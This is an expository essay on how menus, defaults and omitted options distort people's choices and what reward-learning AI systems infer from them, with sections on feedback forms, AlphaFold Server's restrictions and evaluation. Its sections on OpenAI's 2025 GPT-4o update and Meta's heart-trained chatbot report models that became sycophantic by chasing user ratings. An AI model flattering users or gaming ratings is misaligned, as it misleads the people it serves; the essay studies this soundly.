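The order of yes-or-no questions can affect the answers. Kalton and Schuman report an experiment on family income in which some people were asked whether they earned more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until they said no. Others started at $25,000 and went down until they said yes. The share reporting incomes of $15,000 or more was 37.5 per cent in the first group and 63.7 per cent in the second. Incomes do not depend on the order of questions, so at least one version produced many wrong answers.

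The way a menu groups its options can also change what people choose. Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2015), in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set*, had 84 primary care clinicians choose treatments for seven imaginary patients from a computer menu. Every version of a menu contained the same treatments, but some listed the more aggressive drugs individually and others grouped them under one heading. Clinicians were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive drug when the menu grouped them.

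The clinicians may have read each heading as one reasonable course of treatment, so that a group of five drugs counted as one possibility instead of five. Or they may just have noticed the separate entries more easily. The experiment does not establish which explanation is right, and it used imaginary patients. But it does show that a menu's layout can influence trained people choosing within their own field. TfL's decision to put step-free travel under "Access options" could affect people's choices in the same way, though nobody seems to have published a test of it.

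### Defaults

A default can influence both people who read a menu and people who ignore it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group was told to imagine they had moved to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up, and could confirm or change that status. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out. A third group had to choose without a default.

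In the first group, where the default was not to donate, 42 per cent agreed to be donors. The figure was 82 per cent in the second group, where the default was to donate, and 79 per cent in the third, where people had to choose without a default. The third group helps show whether one default pushed people into donating or the other kept them from it. The comparison suggests that most people were willing to donate, and that a default of not donating concealed this. But the question was hypothetical, and having to choose in front of a researcher may also have put some pressure on people.

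In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 experiments on defaults, with more than 73,000 participants in total. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The average effect was 0.68. If the outcome follows a bell curve, a random person from the group with the default would score higher than a random person from the other group about 68 per cent of the time. The effects varied widely, and some experiments found none.

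People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because it feels like something they already have, or because they think somebody recommends it. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested the last explanation in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*. Participants who had to choose a default for organ donation tended to choose the one that matched their own view of whether people ought to donate. Other participants, told only which default policymakers had chosen, inferred what those policymakers thought people should do. The researchers found similar inferences about pension schemes that enrol employees automatically.

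In *Communicating through Defaults*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) report laboratory experiments where one participant set a default for another. People were more likely to keep the default if the person who set it shared their interests. This is consistent with people treating a default as advice, and following it less when they have reason to distrust the adviser. Laziness alone would not explain the difference, since changing the default took the same effort either way.

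Effort clearly matters in other cases. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, used a browser extension to show 40 people different versions of the pop-ups that ask permission to track them online. Moving the "refuse all" button from the first page to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed controls on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. People could refuse in every version, and an extra click is unlikely to have changed how they felt about being tracked. The sample was small, but each person saw many pop-ups, and the experiment ran during their ordinary browsing.

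The effects of a default can also fade. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American workplace pension plans over a longer period than most earlier research. Automatic enrolment had a large effect on who was enrolled at first, but it raised saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income in the long run, because many employees changed jobs and withdrew what they had saved.

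### The dispute over publication bias

All of these averages depend on which experiments researchers publish. If journals prefer striking results, small experiments will mostly be published when they happen to find large effects, and the average of published results will be too high. In 2022 researchers argued about this problem in studies of nudges, which change how choices are presented without changing the options or their prices. Defaults, reminders and simpler wording are all nudges.

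In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 440 effects of nudges from over 200 publications and found an average *d* of 0.43. Changes to the structure of a decision, including defaults, worked better than changes to the information people received. They also saw signs of publication bias, and estimated that correcting for a moderate amount would reduce the average to 0.31, and correcting for a severe amount would reduce it to nearly zero.

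Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied with *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. They applied several models of publication bias to the same data, gave more weight to the models that fitted better, and got an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. But they found the evidence for structural changes inconclusive and accepted that some individual nudges might work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason to Expect Large and Consistent Effects of Nudge Interventions*, objected to averaging such different interventions. A designer learns little from a mean of 0.43 if some nudges have large effects and others have none.

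Evidence from outside academic journals also suggests that the published effects were too large. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained all eligible trials run by two American nudge units, which test such changes for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In a comparable set of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The average effect in the nudge units' trials was still above zero, and most of those trials tested letters, emails and reminders rather than defaults.

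The dispute therefore casts more doubt on the size of the published default effect than on its existence. The average of 0.68 is probably too high, since the experiments behind it appeared in the same journals. The evidence on omitted options is less open to this doubt, because the census test was large and officials planned to report it whatever it showed. But researchers studying omitted options tend to test lists they already suspect are bad. Schuman and Scott deliberately chose four problems that hardly anyone would have named, so their 60 per cent result is weak evidence about the average menu.

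### Telling the explanations apart

If users answer differently when shown two versions of a menu, the menu may have changed their preferences, revealed them, given users information or limited what they could express. That comparison alone can't show which, but additional comparisons can help. The table shows what each explanation predicts if TfL offers the best-lit walk to one group of passengers and not to another.

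| Explanation | If passengers write down what they want before seeing any list | If TfL says that a computer picked the options at random | If both groups see the same full list a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shorter list limited expression | Many already ask for good lighting | The groups still differ | The difference disappears |
| The longer list revealed a preference | Few ask for it | The groups still differ | The difference disappears |
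| The longer list informed passengers | Few ask for it | The difference shrinks | The difference disappears |
| The longer list changed the preference | Few ask for it | The groups still differ | The difference remains |

These predictions are simplified, because several explanations may apply to the same menu, or even the same passenger. Asking people to write first may also make them think harder. But the comparisons in the table are practical, and researchers have already used versions of most of them. Johnson and Goldstein's group without a default and the Census Bureau's second interviews helped to identify the role of limited expression. The programme guide in the television research and the conflicting interests in the default-setting experiments helped to identify the role of information.

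The last column has the least evidence behind it. Longo and Coeckelbergh suggest that technologies have a lasting effect on what people think to ask for, but most of these experiments took only minutes. To test the suggestion, researchers would need to give passengers different menus for months and then ask all of them, without a menu, what they wanted from a journey. Until someone does this, the evidence that menus change what people request remains much stronger than the evidence that menus have a lasting effect on the people themselves.

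These experiments also reveal little about designers. Awad and colleagues said they used forced choices because this was a standard method that let them measure nine features at once. Forcing a choice had a large effect on the answers, but there is no reason to think the researchers wanted cars to discriminate. McKenzie and colleagues linked defaults to the opinions of the people who set them, but users can read an opinion into a default just as easily when the person who set it had none.

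## What an AI system learns from choices made on a menu

The survey experiments on missing options suggest that a voter who picks the economy from a list of five issues may care less about it than one who names it unprompted. Anyone who trains an AI system on such answers has to decide what each one means. The standard approach is reward inference, which infers what people want from the choices they make. It relies on an assumption about the choice set, the options people could actually have chosen. If that assumption is wrong, the system can learn the opposite of what people want, even when everyone has answered honestly.

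### The missing park path

Most reward inference assumes that people usually choose what they value most, but not always. The Boltzmann rule, which borrows a formula from physics, makes the chance of choosing an option rise with the exponential of its value to the chooser:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′))

Here C is the choice set, c is the option the person picked, and θ is a hypothesis about what the person wants. The term r_θ(c) is the value of c to the person if θ is true, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably people pick the best option; when β is 0, they choose at random. Bayes' rule then converts the chance of picking c under each hypothesis into a probability for that hypothesis.

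Suppose a walking app scores three routes across a city.

| Route | Speed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 2 | 0 |
| Side street | 1 | 1 |
| Park path | 0 | 3 |

To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each user cares only about speed or only about quiet, that the two preferences are equally likely at the start, and that β is 1. The app's menu omits the park path, and a user picks the side street.

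A user who wants quiet would pick the side street from this menu with probability e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹), or about 0.73, and a user who wants speed would pick it with probability e¹ / (e² + e¹), or about 0.27. A system that accounts for the menu therefore assigns a 73 per cent probability that a user who picks the side street wants quiet.

If the system assumes that the menu offered all three routes, the two probabilities become e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e³), or 0.114, and e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.245. The probability that the user wants quiet is now only 32 per cent. Someone who wanted quiet would have taken the park path 84 per cent of the time, so the system treats the choice of the side street as a sign that the user wanted something else. This mistake about which options the person had is called choice set misspecification.

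| What the user picks | Probability of "wants quiet" if the system knows the menu | Probability of "wants quiet" if it assumes all three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road, once | 27% | 6% |
| Side street, once | 73% | 32% |
| Side street, five times | 99% | 2% |

More data makes this error worse. Because the system mistakenly treats the park path as available, it counts even a choice of the side street as evidence that people don't want quiet, and a choice of the fast road as stronger evidence. Nobody ever takes the park path, so every choice from the two-route menu raises the probability the system assigns to people wanting speed.

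A menu may give people no way to express a preference. If a fast road and a side street are equally well lit, people who care about lighting choose the same way as everyone else, so a system that knows the menu learns nothing about how much people care about lighting. If the system wrongly assumes that the menu also had a better-lit route, it concludes from the same choices that people don't care.

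Developers can avoid the second outcome fairly easily by storing the options shown with every choice. The journey planner requests described earlier do not include the list the passenger saw, so anyone training on old requests would have to find out which version of the form produced each one.

### Wrong choice sets in simulated worlds

A stored list of options does not always show which ones a person considered, because people can overlook an option in front of them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

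Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds of 20 by 20 squares. Some squares contained lava, and one corner was the goal. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set, and a robot used the Boltzmann rule to infer how much the person minded lava and long journeys. The robot then planned its own route. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the correct choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

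They sorted the errors into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the best route was open to the person.

| Class | The robot's assumed options, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some of them | Yes | 0.040 |
| A2 | All of them and more | Yes | −0.040 |
| A3 | Some of them, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
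| B2 | All of them and more | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of them, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The walking app makes a B2 error about users who want quiet, since their best route is missing from the menu. For users who want speed, the same mistake is an A2 error and does no harm. When one of them picks the fast road, the system assigns a 94 per cent probability to "wants speed", compared with 73 per cent if it had known the menu. If the app were tested only on people in a hurry, the wrong choice set would therefore appear to improve its results.

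Freedman and colleagues also proved that expected regret is zero across A1 and A2 together if the person would pick the same thing from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely with the person's and robot's sets swapped. Swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain, so they cancel on average. A single error can still do harm. The theorem also probably applies to few real menus, because a menu that omits the park path omits it for everyone, and no opposite mistake balances it.

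In class B3, regret reached 24.7 when one simulated person had only two routes, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route the robot considered was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through a lot of lava, the opposite of the truth. But the median regret was zero in every class. Each class had 24 trials, and the worst trial in B3 accounts for about half of that class's mean regret. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong choice set can reverse what a system learns, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

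It is also an early result about toy worlds. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the choice sets at random, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. They did test one error that was more realistic, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava. Regret in that case was 0.666. They suggested that designers err towards assuming a large choice set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. That may suit a robot watching someone in a kitchen, but it is bad advice for app developers who can look up the menu.

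Later work on other mistaken assumptions about people has had mixed results. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated choosers who looked only a few steps ahead. Treating them as if they had seen everything led to poor inferences, and this mistake did much more damage than the short-sightedness itself. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that an arbitrarily small error about how people choose can produce a large error about what they want. In its experiments, however, the error about what people want shrank consistently as the error about how they choose did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that inference that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error about how people choose, while the Boltzmann rule tolerates quite a range of specific errors.

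The Boltzmann rule implies that the odds of choosing the fast road over the side street stay the same whether or not the park path is on the list. *DeepHalo* (2026) points out that people often do not behave this way, because the set of options influences what they prefer, and it proposes a more flexible model. If adding an option changes how much people like the others, a system that uses the Boltzmann rule can misread their choices even when it knows exactly what was on the menu.

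### Menus of answers written by other AI systems

Real people face the missing-option problem when they give the feedback that developers use to train chatbots. They typically pick the best of up to four answers to a question, and an AI system usually writes this option set.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday questions and chose between answers selected to express different values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from security to personal autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same questions to 21 leading language models, whose answers in English fell almost entirely at the secular and autonomous ends. They matched only 41 per cent of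 people's preferences.

When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. Someone who wants an answer that draws on their faith usually has to pick the best of four secular ones. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. They tried four ways of using data from such choices to steer models towards particular values, and none worked well, even when the answers came from 21 different models.

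Simply asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent, and all four methods then worked much better. The models could already write such answers but rarely did so unprompted. The percentages are approximate because an AI model judged which values each answer expressed, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The increase is too large for this imprecision to matter much.

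This is stronger evidence than the gridworld experiments, because it involved real people and training methods that developers use. The system here knows exactly which answers people saw. Knowing the choice set protects a system from false conclusions about options that people weren't shown, but it cannot reveal people's preferences about those options.

### How much a choice can reveal

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, and it carries that much only if all the options are equally likely. A field with four options carries at most two bits. A form with five such fields allows 4⁵ = 1,024 different requests, so it carries at most ten bits.

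Free entry lets users convey far more information. A user of AlphaFold Server, for example, can type in a protein as a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds. A sequence of 300 amino acids can carry about 300 × log₂ 20 ≈ 1,297 bits. Real proteins are not random strings, so their sequences carry less, but still far more than the five-field form.

Defaults further reduce the amount of information in each answer. If 90 per cent of passengers leave a three-option field on its default and the rest divide evenly between the other two options, each answer carries about 0.57 bits on average, out of a possible 1.58.

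These figures measure how many requests a form can distinguish, not how much a system can learn about people from them. A system learns almost nothing about a person from the protein sequence they typed, but it would learn something from a two-bit field asking why they want the result. A million ten-bit requests could also give it a detailed picture of what people tend to want, though only in the categories the form provides.

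The menu can also carry more information than any choice made from it. Suppose a designer considers twenty ways of ranking routes and puts three on the menu. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, so a system that receives the menu along with the choices can get about ten bits from the designer's selection and at most 1.58 bits from a passenger's choice.

Even the bits that a choice does carry may say little about what the person values. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between two options like this:

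log-odds = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in value the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay to it, and η is a pull towards one option for other reasons, such as being the default. If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way few people notice. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three terms, so collecting more journey requests would not show whether passengers value speed or just keep the default.

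Uneven attention can put a ranking in the wrong order even when the majority picks the better answer in every comparison. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. The difference between B and C is obvious, so 88 per cent of people prefer B. A's advantages take careful reading to notice, so only 60 per cent prefer A to B, and the same share prefer A to C. The standard method gives each answer a single score, chosen to best fit all three results, and it ranks B first.

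The ranking example is theoretical, but Xing also examined data. In an experiment on perception, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people answered faster when it was large. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, departed from any single ranking by more than chance would explain, though not by much. Possible causes include uneven attention and the pooling of votes from different people asking different questions.

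### What feedback forms ask about

Many people now encounter these problems when they rate an AI system's answer. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with features that generate text, images or recommendations, and found that 32 collected feedback. The feedback form usually had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often followed by a list of ready-made complaints, a comment box, or both.

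Every form that listed complaints covered the quality of the output, such as its accuracy, relevance or tone. Only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some forms put these a level further down. A few products offered an "Other" option without a box for an explanation.

The wording of the options also caused problems. One form let users complain that a system was "being lazy", and another used the term "overactive refusal". Frik and colleagues tested their own form on 13 eBay users, who took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and mostly did not think of harassment. Some participants who had been assigned a serious problem ignored the thumbs at first because they assumed these were only for voting, and looked for another way to report it. A company could receive few complaints about harm because its product does little harm, because the form has no such option, or because people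 with serious complaints went elsewhere. As in the walking app example, it would be a mistake to read the low number as good news, because that assumes everyone had the option and declined it.

The inspection took place in March 2025, covered only free services in English, and did not aim to measure how common each fault was. eBay funded two of the researchers and employed the other two, and six of the 32 products were its own. These ties matter little for a finding about which options a form contains, since anyone can open the form and check. Frik and colleagues did not test whether products with narrower forms later behaved worse.

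An earlier study, *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about how they used such a form. About 76 per cent had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and 29 per cent had written comments. Among those who wrote comments, raising social or ethical concerns was the least common of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute the focus on performance to the form's design. They may be right, but the form's checkboxes followed a well-known formula for AI systems, "helpful, honest, and harmless", and so included harm. Perhaps most users cared more about wrong answers. The survey had no comparison group with a different form, and its respondents were early adopters, many of whom had worked with AI.

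They also describe how OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with other data, to train the reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. A reward model is a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers use its predictions to train the main system. This improvement came in an area where the feedback form let people say what was wrong. It is reasonable to expect slower progress on faults that a form does not mention, but neither study shows this.

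### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In a shorter statement a few days earlier, quoted on OpenAI's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

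A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can record whether an answer pleased the reader, but not whether a pleasing answer was bad for them, which they may not know at the time. The formal models predict a problem because training on these ratings rewards pleasing answers equally, whether they are good or bad for the reader. OpenAI's report is consistent with this prediction but does not establish it. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings.

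OpenAI's pre-release checks had a similar weakness. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The trial with a small number of users went well because they seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so judging it partly by the same kind of ratings was very unlikely to expose a fault that earned good ratings.

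Users of Meta's chatbot could press and hold an answer to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to train a chatbot. They made three versions, differing only in the weight given to hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a larger one by 28 per cent.

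The chatbots also became more bubbly. When hearts counted for too much, the model produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly, which linked hearts with goodbyes in the training data. The reward model also sometimes marked down justified refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, though these came from other reward models and not from observed harm.

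Han and colleagues had chosen the heart partly because people who used it more often were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. That is a sensible check, but people may return to a chatbot that doesn't serve them well. They also counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, although only about one message in a thousand received one. The heart was in a menu that opened when users held down on a message, which Frik and colleagues list among the designs that make feedback hard to find. Many users may never have discovered the menu, so the heart was not really an option for them.

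This experiment gives much better evidence than the ChatGPT case that a choice in an interface can alter a trained system, because the versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. The designers had assumed that a heart meant satisfaction with an answer, but some users meant it as a goodbye, and the experiment shows that the model learned from both.

People often prefer agreeable answers, but the strength of that preference varies, and it is not always a preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of people's choices between answers. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The difference between the two shares of comparisons was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which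 Zhang and colleagues had built using more varied answers. The effect was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

The collections differed most when users were wrong. For mistaken claims about moral and personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this reflects who was asked, what examples they saw and how the task presented the decision. The data cannot separate these factors, or rule out that the wider range of answers caused the difference. We also cannot infer exactly how people would use thumbs ratings from their choices between two answers, because a person who gives a single answer a thumbs-up has not seen the alternative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes this problem in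 its own analysis of thumbs ratings for Anthropic's Claude, which had no data on how users would have rated a different reply.

Sycophancy can also appear without retraining. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A model that flatters a particular user may be responding to what it has been told about that user, in which case removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its training would not fix the problem.

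### Applying a choice after training

Developers can act on people's choices without training on them. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) compares two ways to use preferences in a prediction system. Developers can build preferences in during training, or they can train the system only to predict and apply preferences afterwards.

Suppose a journey planner estimates the chance that a passenger will miss a connection, and offers a slower, safer route. Let a be how bad it is to take the safer route needlessly, and b how bad it is to miss the connection. The passenger should take the safer route whenever the chance of missing the connection is at least a / (a + b). For someone on the way to a job interview, b might be nine times a, so the threshold is 10 per cent. For someone on a day out, a and b might be equal, so the threshold is 50 per cent.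 A menu could ask passengers which description fits them, and the same trained system could serve both without learning anything from their answers.

If developers instead trained the system to treat every missed connection as nine times worse than a needless delay, it might stop distinguishing between probabilities that matter to the day tripper, and nobody could recover that distinction from its output. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training without preferences is at least as good for every decision of this kind. One condition is that users can apply the best rule to the prediction. When that takes too much effort, building the preference in can be better. Another condition fails for some common ways of weighting errors, so developers would have to check whether this theoretical result applies to their own system.

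## Whether a menu keeps human assumptions out of a restricted AI

A user's choices don't change the trained system if developers apply them only after training. AlphaFold Server, a free website that runs Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, works this way. Users type part of each request and pick the rest from lists. DeepMind also lets some researchers download the model and run it without the lists, so they can check what the lists restrict.

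### The list of molecules on AlphaFold Server

AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules fit together in three dimensions. *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server*, part of a course by the European Bioinformatics Institute, describes the server's input form field by field. Users type proteins, DNA and RNA as strings of letters. They must pick everything else from a list, including ions, chemical modifications and ligands (small molecules that bind to larger ones).

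According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server*, the lists contain "biologically common" entries, and the ligands range from ATP, which carries energy in cells, to chlorophyll. A chemist who has just made a new compound cannot enter it. In Akrich's terms, the script is for a biologist who studies molecules found in nature, not for someone designing a drug.

Users can still do things with the list that its entries don't suggest. The server doesn't represent the membrane around a cell, which affects the shape of many proteins. But EMBL-EBI passes on reports that adding 50 to 100 molecules of a fatty acid from the list, such as oleic acid, imitates a membrane and may even lead the server to predict the right shape.

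In November 2024, Abramson, Adler and colleagues announced in *Addendum* (2024) that DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 3. According to their original paper, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), the model accepts ligands in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Users can also supply their own definition of a molecule, as described in Mintlify's unofficial guide, *Specifying Ligands and Modifications*. Web forms don't have to be stricter. Foldify's *AlphaFold 3*, another online form for the same model, lets users upload custom ligands.

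| | AlphaFold Server | Downloadable AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins, DNA and RNA | Free entry | Free entry |
| Ligands | Fixed list | Standard code, SMILES or the user's own definition |
| Who may use it | Anyone with a Google account, for non-commercial work | Researchers at non-commercial organisations, if DeepMind approves |

The two versions contain the same trained model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the notes that accompany the code, describes the server as having "a more limited set of ligands and covalent modifications". Google DeepMind's *Known Issues* confirms that both versions "use the same model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training. The list therefore limits what users can request without changing what the model has learned. One of the predictions illustrated in Abramson and colleagues' paper places LGK974, an experimental drug, on its target about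 one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) from its measured position. The server's users cannot request such a prediction because a synthetic drug like this is not a biologically common molecule, but the model can make it.

The versions sometimes give different answers to the same request. Before making a prediction, each searches databases for related sequences, and one of the server's filters is roughly 100 times more permissive. Google DeepMind found that this made no difference in large-scale tests, but for one protein-DNA complex the server's prediction had significantly higher confidence. Someone who compared only the outputs might have concluded that the server ran a different model.

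### The reasons for the restrictions

DeepMind has given a commercial reason for limiting access to AlphaFold 3. On launch day in May 2024, one of its scientists told the makers of ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, that the server left out some capabilities, "particularly those relevant to drug discovery" (okovalevskiy, *AlphaFold3 and ChimeraX*). The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes Pushmeet Kohli, a senior DeepMind researcher, on the need to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic Labs is the sister company that developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind.

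Kohli was explaining the limits on access in general, and neither statement explains why any particular ligand was included or omitted. But together they leave little doubt about why new drugs are missing. Even a longer list would not help a chemist at a drug company, because the terms prohibit commercial use of both versions. This fits Joerges's view that power depends on who has the right to use a thing, and rarely on its shape.

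The server also restricts what users can type. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), DeepMind announced that it would block a small number of viral protein sequences. It had concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially add to the risk from similar tools, but it wanted to test request screening before more powerful models arrived. Users learn that their protein is too similar to a restricted one when the job fails.

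Someone who had seen only the form could easily have got these reasons wrong, because leaving out drugs looks like a safety measure and the box for proteins looks unrestricted. The designers' commercial interest affects which requests the server can receive, but the shared weights show that it did not affect the model through the list.

### Training on requests

Developers could carry a menu's assumptions into a model by training it on the requests the menu produced. This did not happen with AlphaFold 3. Abramson and colleagues report that all the scientific datasets used to train it are public, and that none of the structures it was trained on were released after September 2021. The server did not open until May 2024.

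A later model could be different if its developer trained it on requests to the server. A typed protein sequence comes without a measured structure, but an earlier model can supply a predicted one. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on structures predicted by an older system, AlphaFold-Multimer. Doing the same with server requests would give the next model extra practice on the proteins that people ask about. It would also give the model practice on ATP and chlorophyll, but not on new drugs.

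The resulting model might be worse at drug-related tasks, but it would not have learned much about people. A developer who used the same logs to gauge demand could make a larger mistake. The logs contain no requests for new drugs, so a developer who forgot about the list might conclude that nobody wanted new drugs, which is the choice set misspecification described earlier.

### Choosing what to optimise

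A menu can also influence a model without any request entering the training data. Abramson and colleagues found that some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peaked early in training and then declined while others were still improving, so they changed how often each kind of example appeared in training. They chose the final version using a weighted average of many scores, which required someone to decide how much each score should count.

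Suppose a team is choosing between two versions of a model. Version A scores 90 on common ligands and 60 on new drugs, and version B scores 80 on both. If the team weights the two scores equally, B wins by 80 to 75. If it weights them by how often users of the server request each kind of molecule, new drugs get zero weight because the menu omits them, and A wins by 90 to 80. In that case, the omission changes which model the team releases.

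Nothing suggests that AlphaFold 3's developers did this, and they could not have used the server's logs before the server existed. But it would be natural for a company to weight an average by use, and the people doing it may not know why the list is short. Of the ways a menu's assumptions could get into a scientific model, this seems the most likely to go unnoticed.

### Repairs that satisfy the inspectors

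Kumar and Garrabrant worried that engineers who repeatedly repair a system will end up selecting for outputs that fool them. The earlier example can be used to calculate when this happens. Of every 100 designs, 50 were good, and the inspectors passed all of these plus five bad ones, so a design that passed was 91 per cent likely to be good.

Suppose engineers then repair the 45 rejected designs. In 30 cases the repair cures the fault, and in 15 it only hides it. All 100 designs pass a second inspection, and 80 of them are good. The repairs have produced 30 more good designs, but a design that passes is now only 80 per cent likely to be good. If every repair had cured its fault, the figure would have risen to 95 per cent. The danger therefore comes from repairs that address what the inspectors noticed but miss the underlying problem. A menu does not prevent this, because it restricts what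 people ask for, while the inspectors judge the designs that result.

AlphaFold 3's developers made a somewhat similar repair. Some parts of proteins, called disordered regions, have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 represented them as distinctive loose ribbons, but early versions of AlphaFold 3 tended to give them plausible but false compact structures. The developers trained the model to imitate the ribbons and added a term favouring them to the ranking of its predictions. In this case the output that looked right was also closer to the truth, and the developers could check it against a separate set of proteins with known disordered regions.

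That check matters more than anything about the form. Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 8,856 molecular complexes whose structures other scientists had published after the training data ended. They compared the predictions with measurements, so a wrong prediction could not pass just because the developers liked it. The model normally makes 25 predictions for each request, and the software picks one largely by the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The model learned to make that estimate from measured structures, not from ratings. Experiments in structural biology therefore provide much of what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, an audit independent of the system.

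### Human purposes already in the data

Even without any menus, AlphaFold's training data would reflect human choices. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive it learned from, held about 200,000 measured structures when Griffin and colleagues described it. Each is there because somebody thought the molecule was worth studying, found the money and got the experiment to work. Molecules that matter to medicine get more attention than others.

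The archive also records laboratory habits. Scientists often have to crystallise a protein before they can measure it, and some of the chemicals they add to help crystals form show up in the finished structures. Abramson and colleagues kept a list of standard crystallisation aids and excluded them from predictions, so they had to distinguish what belongs to the protein from traces of the experiment.

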